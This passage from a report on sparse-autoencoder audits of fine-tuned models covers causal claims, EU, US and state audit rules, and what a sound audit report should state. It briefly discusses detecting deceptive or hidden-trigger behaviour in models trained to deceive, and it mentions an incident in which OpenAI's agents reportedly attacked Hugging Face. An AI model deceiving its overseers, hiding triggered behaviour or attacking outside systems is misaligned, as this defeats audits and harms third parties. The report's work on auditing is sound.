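For the lender, the third assumption fails if "legal caution" also responds to foreign place names, and the fourth fails if the dictionary has no feature for default risk. Some causal claims don't need all four. For example, the measured effect of removing a stated direction doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary, as the previous section explained. The assumptions matter once the auditor calls the direction "legal caution" and presents it as the reason for the decisions.

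Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers found none either. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves and a single person coded them. Six of the ten also discussed their assumptions in part, without a dedicated section. For the 30, the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which would rarely show whether a paper had such a section.

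The coders also often disagreed about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of papers, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used test scores in place of stated assumptions, depending on how one settles another set of disagreements. Lin and Liu accept that the audit can't show how common the problem is, but their argument that a causal claim depends on its assumptions doesn't rely on the counts.

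Joshi and colleagues ask for something more specific. A causal claim should state the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study is trying to measure, and the interventions the claim covers. It should also state which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. For the second claim, the lender's auditor might write:

- Quantity: the average change in the margin over 1,000 northern applications.
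- Intervention: at one layer, on the last token before the answer, replace the feature's value with its value on the same application with another address, and let later layers respond.
- Explanations not separated: the feature is the normal route, or it can influence the decision but normally contributes little.

This is much less impressive than "the model declines northerners out of legal caution", but another auditor could repeat the test and would know what a different result meant. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that this count depends on how strictly one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

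### When reliable control is enough

Many engineers would say they need a reliable way to change a model's behaviour and don't need the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control what a model does, it may not matter that other explanations would work as well. The evidence for control can also be unusually good, because an auditor can run the same application a thousand times and change one number inside the model. In most observational sciences, such as epidemiology, researchers have to infer effects from cases that differ in many ways at once.

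Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that controls a model on the test cases may fail on new ones, and that one can't tell when it will fail without knowing why it works. They cite edits to models that fail when someone rewords the prompt, and probes that fail on unfamiliar data. Rerunning the model shows exactly what happens when a number changes, but someone still has to establish that the number stands for legal caution.

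The engineers' answer is enough for some purchases. A firm buying a filter for personal data or a monitor for misconduct needs accurate detection on its own traffic, which it can measure without any causal claim. A lender buying a fix for the gap between regions needs the second claim, but if the gap stays closed, it doesn't need to know whether "legal caution" originally caused it. The lender can test the repaired model on new pairs of applications, check that other decisions haven't become worse, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its applicants change.

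The answer is not sufficient when the lender is paying for the explanation itself. The lender needs the third claim, for the particular application, to tell a declined applicant why the model rejected it. It needs the fourth to blame its training data or the company that supplied the data. Suppressing one feature can't assure a lender that the address has no influence by any route. The lender would learn more by changing the address on a large and varied set of applications.

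## What can a seller claim, and what should an audit report disclose?

None of the American and European rules covered here requires an audit of a model's internals, and none accepts a feature or circuit as proof of why a model made a decision. Sellers still need evidence for what they claim about such audits. Some new state laws also set rules for auditors, and a private buyer could copy those rules into a contract.

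### Duties in the European Union

A firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become its legal "provider" under the EU's AI Act, with duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the firm as a provider if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

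Few firms will come close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning all the weights takes roughly as much computation per token as the original training. A firm would therefore have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens of customer-service transcripts would use less than a millionth of the original computation.

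The firm's use of the model matters more. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender in the previous section would probably be the provider of a high-risk system however little it had fine-tuned the model. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions for use must cover accuracy and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. An SAE might supply some of that information, but the article doesn't require one. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to December 2027.

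Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording of Article 86, which lets people ask the organisation that made a decision to explain it. The decision must be based on a high-risk system and significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender might meet this requirement by explaining, if true, that the model recommended a refusal because of a missing credit record and that a loan officer agreed. The wording doesn't mention the model's internals. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article belongs to the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies, so the lender should check separately when it starts to apply.

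Consumer groups want a broader right to explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should include the specific data used and enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. A test that changes only the address would help the lender's northern applicants recognise a violation better than a feature label such as "legal caution" would.

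### Advertising claims in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", the advertiser must have at least that proof.

The FTC applied this rule to Workado, a company that sold a detector for AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text, and that it had been trained only for academic writing. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

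An audit vendor could make the same mistake by testing its labels on web text and then advertising the scores to an insurer whose documents are quite different. No concluded FTC case appears to concern claims about a model's internals. A phrase such as Goodfire's "real understanding" may not be objective enough for the rule to apply. But a claim such as "our audit detects 95% of hidden behaviours" clearly would be, and evidence from a few planted behaviours wouldn't support that claim for ordinary fine-tunes.

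### What bank regulators accept

American bank regulators come closest to recognising evidence from inside a model. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing model risk in banking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data.

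However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. A chat model fine-tuned to assess loans would probably be excluded, but the footnote doesn't define generative AI, so a bank might argue that a model answering only "approve" or "decline" is a classifier. The guidance isn't enforceable, though regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Banks have to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope under their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, so the exclusion may not be permanent.

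Two of the guidance's principles would suit an SAE audit anyway. One is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to question a model, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. The other is that a bank should validate a vendor's product even if the vendor keeps the code, data or method secret. An audit tool bought from a vendor should also be validated, just like the model it examines.

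### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check compliance with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. According to DLA Piper (2026), the compliance audit covers the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks.

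The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the signed law, defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of that many operations. The act's audit provisions give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but they don't mention activations or features. If a developer's own framework promised interpretability tests, the auditor might have to check that the developer ran them, but this wouldn't establish that the tests were any good.

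From January 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to register with the state. The law defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It would therefore usually not apply when a firm privately commissions a search for flattery in its customer-service model.

Several of the law's requirements would still improve a private audit:

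- Auditors must describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods.
- Their reports must list the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in their access.
- They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. No such standard appears to exist for SAE audits.

Registration won't mean that California endorses an auditor's methods, and the public registry must state this prominently. Accountants can meet some of the requirements by following their own profession's standards.

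A companion law, SB 813, may eventually deal with methods more directly. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says the state will designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The groundwork is due by January 2028. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. Its working groups could recommend standards for evidence from model internals, but the law doesn't require them to.

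### What a sound report contains

Since the law leaves the methods open, the buyer has to specify them. Each item below prevents a particular error:

| The report should state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of both models, including adapters and system prompts | Blaming fine-tuning for a change that came from a different release or prompt |
| The dictionary, its layer and its training text | Assuming the model lacks a concept that the dictionary never learned |
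| The dictionary's fit on both models, and the share of the change it missed | Describing the dictionary's errors as effects of fine-tuning |
| The audit prompts and how the auditor chose them | Generalising from prompts that suit one suspected problem |
| How the auditor selected features, and how many it examined | Presenting lucky results as findings |
| Tests of each important label on new text | Trusting a feature's name over its behaviour |
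| Results for random features, and for a search using only outputs | Crediting the SAE with effects that any disturbance would have, or findings that conversation would have produced |
| The strength and side effects of each intervention | Mistaking general damage for control of one behaviour |
| Results from repeat runs | Reporting features that appear in only one dictionary |
| Layers, triggers and behaviours that the audit didn't cover | Taking a clean report as proof of a clean model |

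Lin and Liu have proposed parts of this list for research papers. They want every abstract to state whether the paper claims a cause or only an association, and to name the strategy behind any causal claim. The paper would then number its identification assumptions, give evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For each core assumption, the researchers would run a test, measure how sensitive the result is, or name a finding that would count against it. These disclosures would also fit on the first page of an audit report.

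Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate. Auditors can help prevent this by naming a result that would defeat the claim, which is hard to do vaguely. The lender's auditor could write, for example, "We would withdraw this finding if random directions closed the gap equally well."

Wu and Che give a useful example of how to report fit. When they replaced activations with their atlas's reconstructions, prediction loss rose by at most 0.15 for the panel models, by 0.27 for the audited Mistral and by 1.04 for the audited Qwen. A reader can see that the findings about Qwen rest on a much poorer fit. Wu and Che also limit those findings to their panel and prompts.

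#### Why the number of features examined matters

Suppose an auditor steers a model with 400 features and counts a feature as successful if its effect would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. Even if none of the features has a real effect, about 20 will pass. To judge a report that lists 25 successful features, the reader therefore needs to know that the auditor tried 400.

The auditor can reduce this problem by selecting features on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Of the 20 features that passed by chance, only about one would pass again. The report should give the number of features at each stage, including any that the auditor discarded after reading their labels. To keep the comparison fair, the person running the output-only search shouldn't see the SAE results first and should get about as much time as the SAE team.

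### Three sales sentences rewritten

The sentences below are invented, and so are the figures in the rewritten versions.

*"Our audit shows everything that fine-tuning changed."* No method described so far can support this. A defensible version would be:

> "We compared the two models at layer 20 on 2,000 of your customer conversations. Our dictionary missed 35% of the change in activations there. We examined 120 features. In a second set of conversations, six of them affected the answers more than any of 120 random features did. We did not examine other layers."

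*"We found the reason your model declines northern applicants."* This claims that one feature is the model's normal route to the decision. Evidence from a replacement test would support something narrower:

> "For 1,000 new northern applications, we replaced one direction's value with the value it takes when the same application has a southern address. The decline rate fell from 30% to 26%, and every changed decision went from decline to approve. Random directions changed the rate by at most half a percentage point. We have not explained the rest of the gap or tested the base model."

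*"We have verified that your model contains no deceptive behaviour."* A search that finds nothing is informative only if the method usually finds such behaviour when it is present. The seller could write:

> "We found no deceptive behaviour in your model. The same procedure detected deceptive behaviour in 6 of 10 test models that we had trained to deceive, and wrongly flagged 2 of 10 harmless models. We did not test for behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger."

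The buyer can calculate how much reassurance a clean result offers. Suppose 20 of every 100 models like the buyer's have a problem. The procedure would give a clean result to 8 of those 20 and to 64 of the 80 good ones. The chance that a model with a clean result has a problem is then 8/72, or about 11%, down from 20%. That is useful evidence, but it falls well short of verification. The real figure is less certain than this calculation suggests, because ten test models of each kind are too few to measure the error rates well, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones.

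### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to please it. The Illinois bill allows payment but forbids making any of the payment depend on the result. It also bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. Under that wording, Goodfire could not conduct the required audit of Anthropic while Anthropic remained an investor in Goodfire.

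California's law forbids auditors from evaluating their own work, including systems or controls that they materially designed or operated for the client. A vendor that helped a firm fine-tune its model or remove a fault couldn't then conduct a covered audit of that work. A private buyer could adopt the same rule by hiring one company to look for problems and another to fix them, since a vendor that sells both services might gain from finding problems that barely matter. Neither law removes the auditor's interest in being hired again.

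Free access can also make an auditor dependent on whoever provides it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free API credits for the investigation. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. Few auditors could have paid for that work themselves, however, so a report should disclose free computing power and access along with fees.

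Buyers should also check what an "independent audit" of a vendor examined. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an outside audit of the company found no exceptions. SOC 2 is a standard for how a company protects customer data, so the result is relevant to a firm about to hand over its model's weights. It isn't evidence that Goodfire's labels or causal claims are accurate.

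### Trade secrets and repeat tests

A second auditor can check the main results even if the vendor refuses to publish its dictionary and the buyer doesn't want to publish its model, since repeating an intervention doesn't require the whole dictionary. The vendor could disclose only the directions behind its findings and the exact settings, and give the second auditor confidential access to both models.

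This would not reveal whether the vendor searched fairly. To check that, the second auditor needs the whole dictionary and a record of every feature the vendor tried. The vendor could share this confidential material on terms like those in the Illinois bill, which gives the auditor unredacted documents but lets the developer require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. Under the bill, developers can redact what they publish but generally must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

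The contract should specify in advance what counts as a successful repeat. In the lender's example, replacing the direction's value reduced the share of applications declined by 4 percentage points. If the replacement has the same effect on another 1,000 applications of the same kind, the measured reduction could still vary by chance between about 2 and 6 points. A reduction of 3 points would therefore support the original finding, while no reduction would be a good reason to question it.

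The buyer also needs copies of everything required to repeat the analysis, since hosted tools can disappear, as Goodfire's SAE demo interface did. California will require registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. A private contract could require the same for both models, the dictionary, the prompts and the code. If the vendor refuses both this and a confidential third-party check, the buyer can still use the findings as leads to test on the model's outputs, but shouldn't pay for them as independently verifiable evidence.
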